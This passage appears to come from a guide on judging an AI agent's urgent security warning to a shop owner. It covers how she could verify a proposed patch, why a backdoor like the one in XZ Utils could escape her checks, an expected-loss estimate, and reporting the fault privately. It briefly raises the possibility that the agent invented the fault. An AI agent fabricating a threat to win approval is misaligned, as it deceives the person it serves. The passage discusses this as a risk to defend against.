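The hardest claim to verify is that the patch removes the threat and does nothing else. Her checks show that the maintainers endorse the patch, and her test would reveal if it broke the shop, but none of these steps would detect a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils. She could look for the evidence that maintainers use, such as a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, if the project has published one.

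The checks before installation might take her 15 minutes. If the attack rate and losses are the same as in the earlier invented case, and there is an even chance that the agent's warning is genuine, that delay adds about $6 to the expected loss. Approving the agent's original request immediately would cost $1,500 on average.

She may also find no advisory. The agent could have invented the fault or found a real one that the maintainers have not yet announced. Either way, she can report the claimed fault to the maintainers privately through the contact address on the project page and switch off image uploads while she waits, without installing anything.
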